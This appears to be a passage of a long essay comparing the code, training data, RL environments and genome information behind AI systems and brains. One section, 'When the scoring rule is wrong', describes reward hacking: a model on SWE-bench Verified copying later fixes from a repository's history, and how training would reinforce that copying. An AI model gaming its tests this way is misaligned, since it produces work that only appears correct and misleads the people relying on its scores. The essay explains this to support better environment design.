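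Replacing hand-written code with learning changes who does the programming. Some people label data while others write the tools for managing it, according to *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), Full Stack Deep Learning's notes on a lecture Karpathy gave as Tesla's head of AI. He expected the method to spread wherever a good program is hard to write but easy to test, and he was certain that AGI would be built this way.

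Karpathy's definition also changes what counts as a short program. At forty characters each, the 500 lines of Google's new system would fill about 20,000 bytes. If a pair of sentences takes 200 characters, its 300 million pairs take 60 gigabytes, three million times as much as the code. Counting that data as source code makes the new system 3,000 times longer than the old system's 500,000 lines. But the old system also learned from data, and a trillion words would fill about six terabytes. If that data counts too, neither system is short, and the old one may be longer.

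Still, there is a good reason to keep code and data separate. Most of the people who wrote the sentences Google's translator learned from didn't work for Google and would have written them anyway, whereas a programmer has to write every line of a rule-based translator on purpose. Tesla's data is more like code in this respect, because people had to label examples for the network to learn from.

### Where the human ingenuity went

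The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, agreeing that Sutton's examples were good but drawing a different conclusion. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), Brooks argued that search and learning succeeded only because people designed them cleverly, so none of the examples is a victory for computation alone. A reader's response, *Rodney Brooks* (2019), highlights his point that most machine-learning problems still needed a person to design a suitable network.

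Stockfish's development supports his view. By version 16.1, its main network was on its eighth architecture, and the engine had a second network for quickly judging lopsided positions. In version 18, the network's input includes threats between pieces, a human idea about chess that the developers put back in after removing the hand-written evaluation.

Computers can do some of the designing too. Dean's *Deep Learning to Solve Challenging Problems* describes a program that proposes network designs, trains each one for a few hours and uses the results to make better proposals. After about 20,000 rounds, it produced image classifiers that beat the best hand-designed ones. But people had chosen which kinds of design the program could try. Human researchers also designed the transformer, which appeared at about the same time and had far more influence.

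In computer vision, the part that people write by hand became short and general. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks keep one piece of built-in structure, convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. This builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. For a layer that takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels and produces one number per pixel, connecting every input to every output would require 2.5 billion weights, while a convolution with a three-by-three grid needs nine. A programmer can write this assumption in a few lines, and it applies to cats, tumours and road signs alike.

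Attention is also built-in structure. It assumes that comparing tokens in pairs can identify what matters, and it takes up only part of a 44-line function in microgpt. Brooks is therefore right that people still supply important ideas, but this barely weakens the claim that the code is short. It has more bearing on how hard the code is to discover. The idea behind attention helps almost everywhere but took decades to find, unlike a rule for roundabouts, which is easy to think of and helps only there.

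Short code can still need a lot of compute. Dean notes that many of the key ideas in deep learning date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when computers were too slow to use them on anything beyond toy problems. In 2012, Google had a much better neural speech recognizer, but a rough calculation showed that running it for users on ordinary processors could require doubling the number of computers in the company's data centres. Google designed its own chips instead, and the first ones ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than other processors of the time.

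### Does the lesson cover language models?

Sutton doubts that language models fit his argument, even though their code contains hardly any knowledge of language and they improve with more compute. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expected the supply of text to run out and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake he had described.

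Sutton's essay already supported this view by calling for agents "that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain our discoveries. Patel answered that learning from text and learning from experience are compatible, because a model that has read a lot is a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Karpathy similarly argued that animals don't start from nothing, since evolution gives them a great deal at birth, and he sees pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. You On AI's *The Bitter Lesson* reports a related objection from historians of AI, who think that large systems absorbed human knowledge more than they replaced it.

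The replies are convincing about code length. Whether the knowledge comes from books or from experience affects how much data somebody has to find, but hardly affects how long the code is. Reinforcement learning also gives today's models some of the experience that Sutton wants.

He could still be right that today's models lack an important algorithm that would let them keep learning as they act. His own principles suggest its code would be short, since he wants builders to leave out everything the system could discover for itself.

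## Counting the training data and environments

Today's models discover much less on their own than Sutton would like. Their developers supply the rest through training text and practice tasks, and some researchers think this material defines a model far more than its code does. James Betker argued for a strong version of this view in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), a blog post written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He had noticed that models trained on the same data ended up alike; for example, large image generators of two different designs produced the same images. He concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that names like ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets.

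Betker's claim applies only to models with enough weights and enough training time. A table of which letter follows which, the first stage of microgpt, would never match a transformer, however many names it was trained on. Other designs might match one eventually but would need too much compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes an experiment in which an older recurrent network needed 26 times as much compute as a transformer to do equally well. Betker gave no measurements, and his claim is most plausible for good designs with plenty of compute. If it holds for those, developers could swap one short program for another and get much the same model, and the program's length would be a very poor guide to what the model can do.

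Forecasters often divide AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, who now runs the technical side of the AI company Zyphra, says he thinks a large part of that remainder is better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, although he considers the two designs practically identical. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages. Qwen3's also included vast amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it similar to the tests developers use to compare models.

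Millidge admits he doesn't offer detailed evidence. In his example, Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better, and some of the improvement may come from data that prepares the model for benchmarks but helps with little else. He proposed a fairer test, in which an old design and a new one are each trained on old data and on new data, with the same compute each time. A small version of this experiment, using designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, supports his view. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score about twelvefold, while the newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. But the models were tiny and most of the tests were multiple-choice. Larger models have more capacity to absorb mediocre text, so careful selection may help them less.

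Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* extends the argument to the whole history of deep learning, linking each milestone to the first large-scale use of a new data source: ImageNet, the web, human ratings, and automatic checkers such as compilers. But the ImageNet contest ran for two years before a neural network won it, so that advance required both the data and a program that could learn from it.

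### Terabytes of text

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 132 terabytes. An ordinary compression program might shrink it to a third, or 44 terabytes. A language model can shrink it further by giving likely tokens shorter codes, using about −log₂ *p* bits for a token with probability *p*. At one bit per character, the text would take 16.5 terabytes. Unpacking it would also require the model, whose 1.6 trillion weights add about 3 terabytes at 16 bits each.

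At forty characters per line, nanochat's 8,000 lines of code take up 320 kilobytes. DeepSeek's uncompressed training text is about 400 million times as large. PyTorch's 1.19 million lines would take up 48 megabytes, and the training text is nearly three million times as large as that.

These figures, like the earlier bound on the information in a model's weights, are only upper limits. They greatly overstate how much the data specifies, because much of the text is repetitive or useless. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, measured the repetition in 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Basic filtering left 36 trillion tokens, and removing near-duplicate pages across the whole archive reduced that to 4 trillion.

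They found near-duplicates with a method called MinHash, which splits each page into overlapping runs of five words. A hash function turns every run into a number that looks random, and MinHash keeps the smallest number for each page. If two pages share a fraction *s* of their combined runs, their smallest numbers match with probability *s*. The researchers used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group matched. The probability of that is

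1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

Pages with 90% of their runs in common almost always match. At 75%, they match about 77% of the time, and at 50% only about 5% of the time.

Removing duplicates across all snapshots eliminated eight-ninths of the text, but models trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens did hardly better than models trained on text with all the duplicates. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that the researchers kept was worse for training than the text they removed, and it contained more advertisements and meaningless lists of keywords. The researchers had started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, so good pages that stayed online for years probably counted as duplicates in the older ones. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. The number of distinct bytes is therefore also a poor measure of what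 the data contributes.

Outsiders usually can't look any further into a developer's data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed set of disclosure requirements. Of these, 37 adequately reported how much data the model had trained on, but only three reported the mix of subjects and two the mix of languages. None of the 27 releases that published weights but little else gave access to the training code. Llama's first report listed its sources and how much text came from each, but later Llama reports didn't.

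### Comparing datasets with everything else fixed

A better way to measure the contribution of data is to change only the data. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion weights, keeping the design and the number of training tokens the same. For each version of the dataset, they trained two models on different random samples and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of a lucky sample.

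They used this method to choose filters. Starting with more than 50 statistics about web pages, they picked 16 possible rules, tested each one and kept three. These rules remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they discarded about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. A programmer could write all three in a few lines, but finding them took a lot of computation. The whole project trained more than 70 models and used about 80,000 hours on H100 chips, over 3,000 times as much chip time as nanochat's January run.

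The finished dataset, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens. To make a more selective version, the researchers had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at grade-school and middle-school level. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3. The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. An identical model trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu scored 37% and 57%.

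This filter keeps the pages that a language model would rate as educational. That description is only one sentence long, but it relies on the 70 billion weights of the Llama model that supplied the ratings, much as an import statement relies on the code it imports.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a similar comparison, with a model of 3.36 billion weights and 60 billion training tokens. On the easier ARC questions, the model scored 73.65% after training on FineWeb-Edu, 70.20% on the DCLM dataset and 60.77% on C4, an older web collection. But the order depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) also found FineWeb-Edu better on MMLU and ARC, but DCLM did better on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. DCLM's filter favours conversational explanations, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. So "quality" partly means similarity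 to whatever the test measures, as Millidge himself says.

Estimates of how much compute good data saves vary for the same reason. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next-best public dataset needed about 300 billion. That is an eightfold difference, on a test that suits FineWeb-Edu. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites reported gains of six to nine times from filtering and machine-written text combined.

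GPT-2 gives a lower figure. OpenAI probably trained it on about 100 billion tokens, including many repeats, and Karpathy later matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Some of that saving came from avoiding repeats and from choosing a better amount of text for the model's size. That leaves a gain of roughly two to four times from data quality, though nobody knows exactly how OpenAI trained GPT-2. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes roughly breaks down nanochat's saving and attributes a larger share to data.

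The order of the training data can matter too. The plan for that order is called a curriculum, and in the code it is a handful of settings. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained first on 10 trillion tokens of broad text, then on 1 trillion tokens from the same collection, filtered much more strictly, and finally on 0.9 trillion tokens that included long documents and examples of reasoning.

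### Tasks to practise

Reinforcement learning needs tasks as well as text. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a training environment as a setting and the actions a model can take in it. Each task adds instructions and a scoring rule.

| Setting | Task | Tools | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software project | Fix a bug | Reading, editing and running files | The project's tests pass |
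| A copy of Airbnb | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates | Clicking and typing | The answer is correct |
| A copy of Excel | Summarize revenue by region | Spreadsheet functions | The result matches a reference |

Task difficulty matters because methods like GRPO compare each attempt with the average for its task. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing. When a model succeeds 2% of the time, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success, while 64 attempts have a 73% chance. Developers told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2 or 3% and might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%. A good collection also has some tasks that are still too hard, which the model can learn from later.

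SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 startups that build environments. Some of these startups hire programmers to copy popular websites. Older data-labelling companies now sell environments as well, and AI laboratories make their own. Four US companies hold more than 75% of the overall training data market, according to an industry count cited by Lawfare.

SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs around $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Single tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Even that is small next to spending on compute, which one projection put at about $19 billion for OpenAI's research in 2026. Mechanize, which sells environments,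 estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute. It argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories should therefore pay for fewer, carefully made tasks instead of generating huge numbers automatically, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Nobody publishes a total number of tasks, but their prices allow a rough guess. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. If each needed only 50 lines for its setup, instructions and checks, the total would be 25 million lines, about 20 times the length of PyTorch. The real figure could be much lower, since tasks share code and some of the money would pay for the settings. AI can also write much of the code. Even so, the environments could easily contain more code than all the training software counted so far.

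Much of this resembles the hand-written rules that learning was supposed to replace, although none of it is core code. A copy of Airbnb, for example, mainly teaches a model to use websites like Airbnb. Millidge compares the industry to the era of expert systems, when researchers such as Lenat wrote down what specialists knew. Now the specialists provide worked examples instead of rules. Millidge thinks a system that needs this much effort still lacks "the critical core of learning", which made him somewhat more doubtful that AGI is close.

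This objection affects the line count directly. As the term is used here, an AGI should be able to learn a new job without anyone first building a copy of the workplace. If today's models can learn only the skills that somebody has built an environment for, then programs like nanochat are missing part of the algorithm, and we can infer little from their length about how much code an AGI would need. If practice on enough environments prepares a model for jobs nobody has simulated, the environments are more like an education, which Turing and Carmack also didn't count as part of the program.

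In September 2026, Millidge told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. He thought it possible but unlikely that models would remain excellent in their training environments and disappointing outside them. Byrnes expects that future AGI will not depend on training data for its abilities at all. If he is right, the terabytes counted above describe only the current approach.

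### When the scoring rule is wrong

A model can learn something from a scoring rule that the rule's author never intended. To make the software project task in the table, a developer restores a real project to the moment before somebody fixed a bug. The model has to repair the bug and earns a score of 1 if the project passes its tests. But the folder may still contain the project's full history, including the later version with the fix. Barber and Denain note that a model working on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of such tasks, looked at later versions.

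Suppose the model makes 64 attempts. In one, it works out the repair itself. In four, it searches the history and copies the fix. The other 59 fail. The average score is 5/64, or about 0.08, so each of the five successes gets the same positive multiplier, about 0.92. Since four of the five successes are copied fixes, training encourages copying more than real repair, and in later rounds the model searches the history more often. Eventually every attempt might succeed by copying, at which point all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from the task. It would then have practised copying, which won't help with a new bug that nobody has fixed yet.

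Deleting the later versions takes only a line or two of code, but the problem is hard to notice because the scores look excellent. Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to this kind of cheating was the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking. Auriel Wright, who used to work on reinforcement learning at Google, told Lawfare that researchers don't want broken environments because they make models worse.

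### An environment as short as the rules of chess

AlphaZero needed almost none of this material. Its environment was the rules of the game, which a programmer can write for chess in a few hundred lines. The scoring rule was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

AlphaZero uses a neural network that looks at a position and gives two outputs: a probability *p* for each legal move and a prediction *v* of the final result. Before moving, the program explores possible continuations. At each position, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

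*Q*(*a*) + *c* *p*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result predicted so far after move *a*, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, and *c* sets how much to explore. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. During training, AlphaZero does this 800 times before each move, then chooses among the moves according to how often it tried them.

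After the game, the program trains the network on every position with the loss

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where *z* is the actual result and π(*a*) is the share of tries that went to move *a*. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.) If the network gave a move 10% but the search spent 60% of its tries on it, training pushes the 10% towards 60%. The network learns to guess at once what the search took 800 steps to find. With a better network the next search is better too, and so on.

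The program always plays against itself, so the games get harder as it improves and nobody has to arrange a curriculum. AlphaZero played 44 million games in its chess training, which took nine hours on about 5,000 chips. No person wrote any of this game data, which would fill several gigabytes.

Few useful skills have rules as short as those of chess. Mathematics comes closest, because a program of modest size can check every step of a formal proof. But somebody still has to choose which theorems are worth proving, whereas the goal of a chess game is fixed. Making a program faster without changing its output also has a simple test. There is no such test for writing a good program from scratch, because many different solutions pass the same tests and some are much easier to maintain.

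A very short rule can score how well a system runs a company, such as Byrnes's billion dollars a year in revenue. But the outcome depends on customers, competitors, employees and courts, and no program of a few hundred lines can simulate them. A system also can't try running a real company 44 million times in nine hours. Medicine and teaching have the same problems, and their results may take years to appear. For skills like these, developers must build an approximate environment, train the system on records of what people did, or let it learn slowly on the job, as Sutton wants.

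A general learner could also practise on short environments and apply what it learned elsewhere. So far this works better for some subjects than for others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that the skills they teach transfer less well than those taught by other kinds of tasks.

### Copying abilities without the code

Developers can reproduce some of a capable model's abilities through distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. They don't need the teacher's training data, environments, code or weights, or any knowledge of how it was trained.

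In the simplest version, the developers send the teacher many questions, collect its answers and train the student to predict them, with the same loss as in pretraining. If they also have the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn more from each token. An ordinary document shows only that the next word was "Paris", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "Lyon" was more plausible than "banana". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The 3% doesn't include the teacher's own training, which the student depends on.

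Distillation is also a standard way to combine a company's own models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The student writes its own answers, and for each token the loss compares its probabilities *q* with the teacher's probabilities *p*:

loss = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*), summed over all possible tokens.

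If the student gives "Paris" and "Lyon" 50% each while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.51. The loss falls to zero when their probabilities match. Because the student trains on its own answers, it learns to correct the mistakes it makes.

Distillation has become a political dispute. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) that three US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. It is standard, as DeepSeek's use of its own specialists confirms,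 but the companies may still have broken the American developers' terms.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers who sell developers in China cheap access to restricted American models, and lists distillation among the uses. But Chinese laboratories also buy training material directly. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies, which have also supplied some environments. DeepSeek-V4 uses new forms of attention, so its developers were doing algorithmic work of their own too.

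Somebody would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs to separate these causes, and outsiders don't have the data to do that. Whatever the answer, the length of a distilled model's training code is poor evidence of what it took to create the model's abilities. That code can be as short as nanochat because another company has already paid for the experts, environments and failed experiments.

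## Comparing code with the human genome

A newborn child also starts with the result of a long process. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and parents pass on the result mostly as DNA. A child can grow up to learn any intellectual task that people can learn, which meets the definition of AGI used here. The size of the genome should therefore put a rough upper limit on how much information a general learner needs at the start.

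### From base pairs to megabytes

Each strand of DNA is a chain of units called bases. There are four kinds of base, so recording one takes two bits. Each base determines its partner on the opposite strand, so a pair also takes only two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs, or 6.2 billion bits, which is 775 megabytes. According to UC Santa Cruz (2022), this count includes nearly 200 million base pairs that researchers added when they finally read the whole genome. Everyone inherits a copy of the genome from each parent, but the two copies are so similar that recording their differences would add only a few megabytes.

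Compression reduces the total less than one might expect. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) describes a program that compresses DNA much as a language model can compress text, by predicting each base from the ones before it. It does this partly by finding earlier stretches it can copy. The program compressed the complete genome to about 539 megabytes, the best result in its benchmark at the time. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reports that a small language model trained on DNA used 1.47 bits per base, or about 570 megabytes.

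Kurzweil assumed a much bigger saving. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reports a calculation in which lossless compression reduces the genome to about 50 megabytes. Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* gives a figure of only 23 megabytes, because a sequence called Alu occurs hundreds of thousands of times and Kurzweil counted such repeats as redundant. But the copies have mutated over time, and lossless compression has to record every difference. If a sequence of 300 bases had 300,000 copies, each with a random 10% of its bases changed, each copy would still take about 190 bits, compared with 600 uncompressed, and this one family of repeats would fill seven megabytes.

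A better reason for a low figure is that most of the genome seems to do very little. If a stretch of DNA matters, mutations there tend to be harmful, and natural selection removes them, so researchers can look for stretches that have changed less than chance would predict. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* did this with inserted and deleted bases, and its estimate has a range of 7.1 to 9.2%. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead used genetic differences among living people and estimated that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9% of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins.

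Other methods give a wider range. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compared 240 mammals and found strong signs of selection at 3.5% of bases, although about 13% may be under some selection. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) puts the upper limit from such comparisons at about 15%, and contrasts this with the 80% that the ENCODE project once classed as functional. ENCODE counted any DNA with biochemical activity, which is a much weaker test. Di and colleagues found that even in active enhancers, which help switch genes on, 91% of mutations make practically no difference.

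The last factor is the share that is relevant to the brain. Kurzweil put it at half, which is a guess. The share is hard even to define, because a brain cell needs most of the same basic machinery as a liver cell. The table below uses shares of 10%, 50% and 100%.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 775 MB | 775 MB | 775 MB |
| After compression | 539 MB | 539 MB | 775 MB (none) |
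| Share under selection | 3.5% | 8.2% | 15% |
| Share for the brain | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Result | 1.9 MB | 22 MB | 116 MB |
| Equivalent lines of code | 190,000 | 2.2 million | 11.6 million |

The middle result is close to Kurzweil's final figure of 25 megabytes, although his compression step was wrong. The calculation assumes that functional DNA compresses as well as the rest, but it probably compresses less well because it contains fewer repeats.

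The table converts megabytes into lines at ten bytes per line. A forty-character line of source code takes up forty bytes, but ordinary compression shrinks code to roughly a quarter of its size, and comparing compressed DNA with compressed code is fairer. On that basis, nanochat's 8,000 lines come to 80 kilobytes, so the middle estimate is about 275 times as large. Megatron-LM with its utilities comes to 2.7 megabytes, a little above the low estimate, and PyTorch's main code comes to 12 megabytes. Carmack's 30,000 lines would be 300 kilobytes, less than a sixth of the low estimate.

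### What Page, Kurzweil and Byrnes concluded

In a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2007, Larry Page said that a person's DNA is about 600 megabytes compressed, smaller than any modern operating system, according to the transcript in *Google Founder*. *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007) reports that he concluded the brain's algorithms probably weren't very complicated and that AI would need a lot of computation more than clever algorithms. Page's 600 megabytes was a good estimate, but it gives little support to his conclusion because, at ten bytes per line, it would allow a program of 60 million lines, fifty times as long as PyTorch.

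Kurzweil converted his 25 megabytes into a million lines of code, or 25 bytes per line. Terry Sejnowski, who ran a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain. Kurzweil later explained that he was answering people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines. Even the full genome is good evidence against that estimate.

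Steven Byrnes has made a far lower guess for the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception, planning and language. He thinks the genome's size sets only a very loose upper limit, because so much of the genome deals with things like making proteins. He believes that the neocortex runs one learning algorithm throughout, so a programmer who already had that algorithm would mainly need a list of which regions connect to which, and how, plus a few settings for each region, such as when it should stop learning. Byrnes guessed, with very low confidence, that the list and settings would take a few kilobytes, or a few hundred lines. His guess leaves out the algorithm itself and everything outside the neocortex, including whatever makes a baby pay attention to speech.

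*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives some support for a single algorithm. The parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing are wired quite similarly, and neuroscientists have long suspected that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. But each area has its own peculiarities, and nobody knows how many kilobytes those would take.

### The genomic bottleneck

By any count, the human genome is much too small to list the brain's connections, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Very simple animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with an entry for every pair of them needs about 91,000 entries, which would easily fit in its genome of 100 million base pairs.

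A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must therefore contain rules that produce the connections as the brain grows. One short rule, such as connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, can wire a grid of any size. A more flexible method sets the probability of a connection between each pair of cell types. With 100 types, 10,000 probabilities describe a network with any number of neurons. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes earlier work in which an evolutionary search over such probabilities produced networks with some built-in ability to compute and control movement.

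Zador thinks these rules give animals many innate behaviours as well as the ability to learn. For example, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In his account, evolution is an outer training loop that runs over generations, and learning is an inner loop that runs within one lifetime.

If so, part of the genome corresponds to a model's trained weights rather than its code. An AI could learn the same things from data, so its core code could be shorter than an estimate based on the whole genome. Zador drew a different lesson, that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. He wrote in 2019 that neural networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Transformers have since made that comparison out of date without copying the brain's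 wiring, which makes his conclusion less convincing. However, they needed far more words than any child hears.

### Generating a large network from a small one

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they used two neural networks, a large one that performs a task and a much smaller one that acts as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label of, for example, ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair generates all the connection weights in the large network.

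The researchers wanted a small network *G* that minimises

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *λH*(*G*),

where *E*₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, *H* is the amount of information in the small network, and *λ* sets how much that information counts. In practice, they chose a size for the small network and reduced the error as far as they could. They first trained the large network briefly on the task. Then they trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, used its output as the large network's new starting weights, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

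Their first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 weights, and the small networks that generated them had 1,973 in total, a 322-fold compression. At 32 bits per weight, that is about eight kilobytes instead of 2.5 megabytes. The large network got 94% of new digits right with no further training, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. With 1,038-fold compression, it got 79% right. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their typical sizes.

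| Task | Compression | Before further training | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked on two Atari games. In BeamRider, the large network had 3.3 million weights and played well from the start even after about 3,500-fold compression. The network controlling a simulated running cheetah was harder to compress. It had only 6,092 weights, and the main experiments compressed it 4.9-fold. Cheetahs whose networks started from random weights often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network adapted much faster than an uncompressed one that had learned under normal gravity.

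Transfer to other image tasks gave mixed results. The network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits. The network generated for colour photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started with a full copy of the trained weights, although the compressed description was 92 times smaller. When the researchers transferred only the first layer and gave the others random weights, the generated version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of that layer. Transferring the last two layers slowed learning. Early layers probably detect features that many images share, while later ones are specific to the original categories.

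On the original photographs, compression improved the network's initial performance but didn't make it learn any faster. The experiment is therefore better evidence about inherited abilities than about learning algorithms, which matter more for a general learner. Training on the task also supplied the information that the small network stored. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is biologically unrealistic because evolution can't copy trained connections back into DNA.

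Compression of a few hundred or a few thousand times is also well short of the 600,000 times that the brain would require. But larger networks may compress further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. The minimum size of the small network therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Whether a network that small could still do anything useful depends on how regular the wiring is.

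Two later studies extend the idea to recurrent networks. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that generated weights did as well as directly trained ones on two memory tasks and were much more compressible. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact genome were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones. Letting connections change during use helped the grown networks adapt, but their initial wiring mattered more. The comparison with random networks is uncertain because it included only 65 competent ones, and their weights followed a different distribution.

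### Objections to the comparison

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers rejected the premise that the brain's design is in the genome. He called the genome the data and the development of the organism the program, because cells build a brain by responding to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he said Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists had to find out by experiment what RHEB does, and its effects depend on several other proteins.

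Kurzweil replied that he was using the genome only to set an upper limit on the complexity of the brain's design, not proposing to work out the brain from DNA. *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) answered that the size of the genome sets no such limit, because development keeps adding information. Myers compared this to counting the transistors in an Intel chip, which doesn't show how much information is in Microsoft Word.

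Myers is right that development needs more than DNA, but the extra information is probably small or easy to replace. The cell works like an interpreter for the genome, and DNA encodes most of the cell's machinery. Chance affects where individual connections form, but people with different connections can all learn, so a designer could use random numbers for those details. The Intel example is about learning rather than development, since programmers wrote Word and added it from outside, much as teachers and books add knowledge to a brain.

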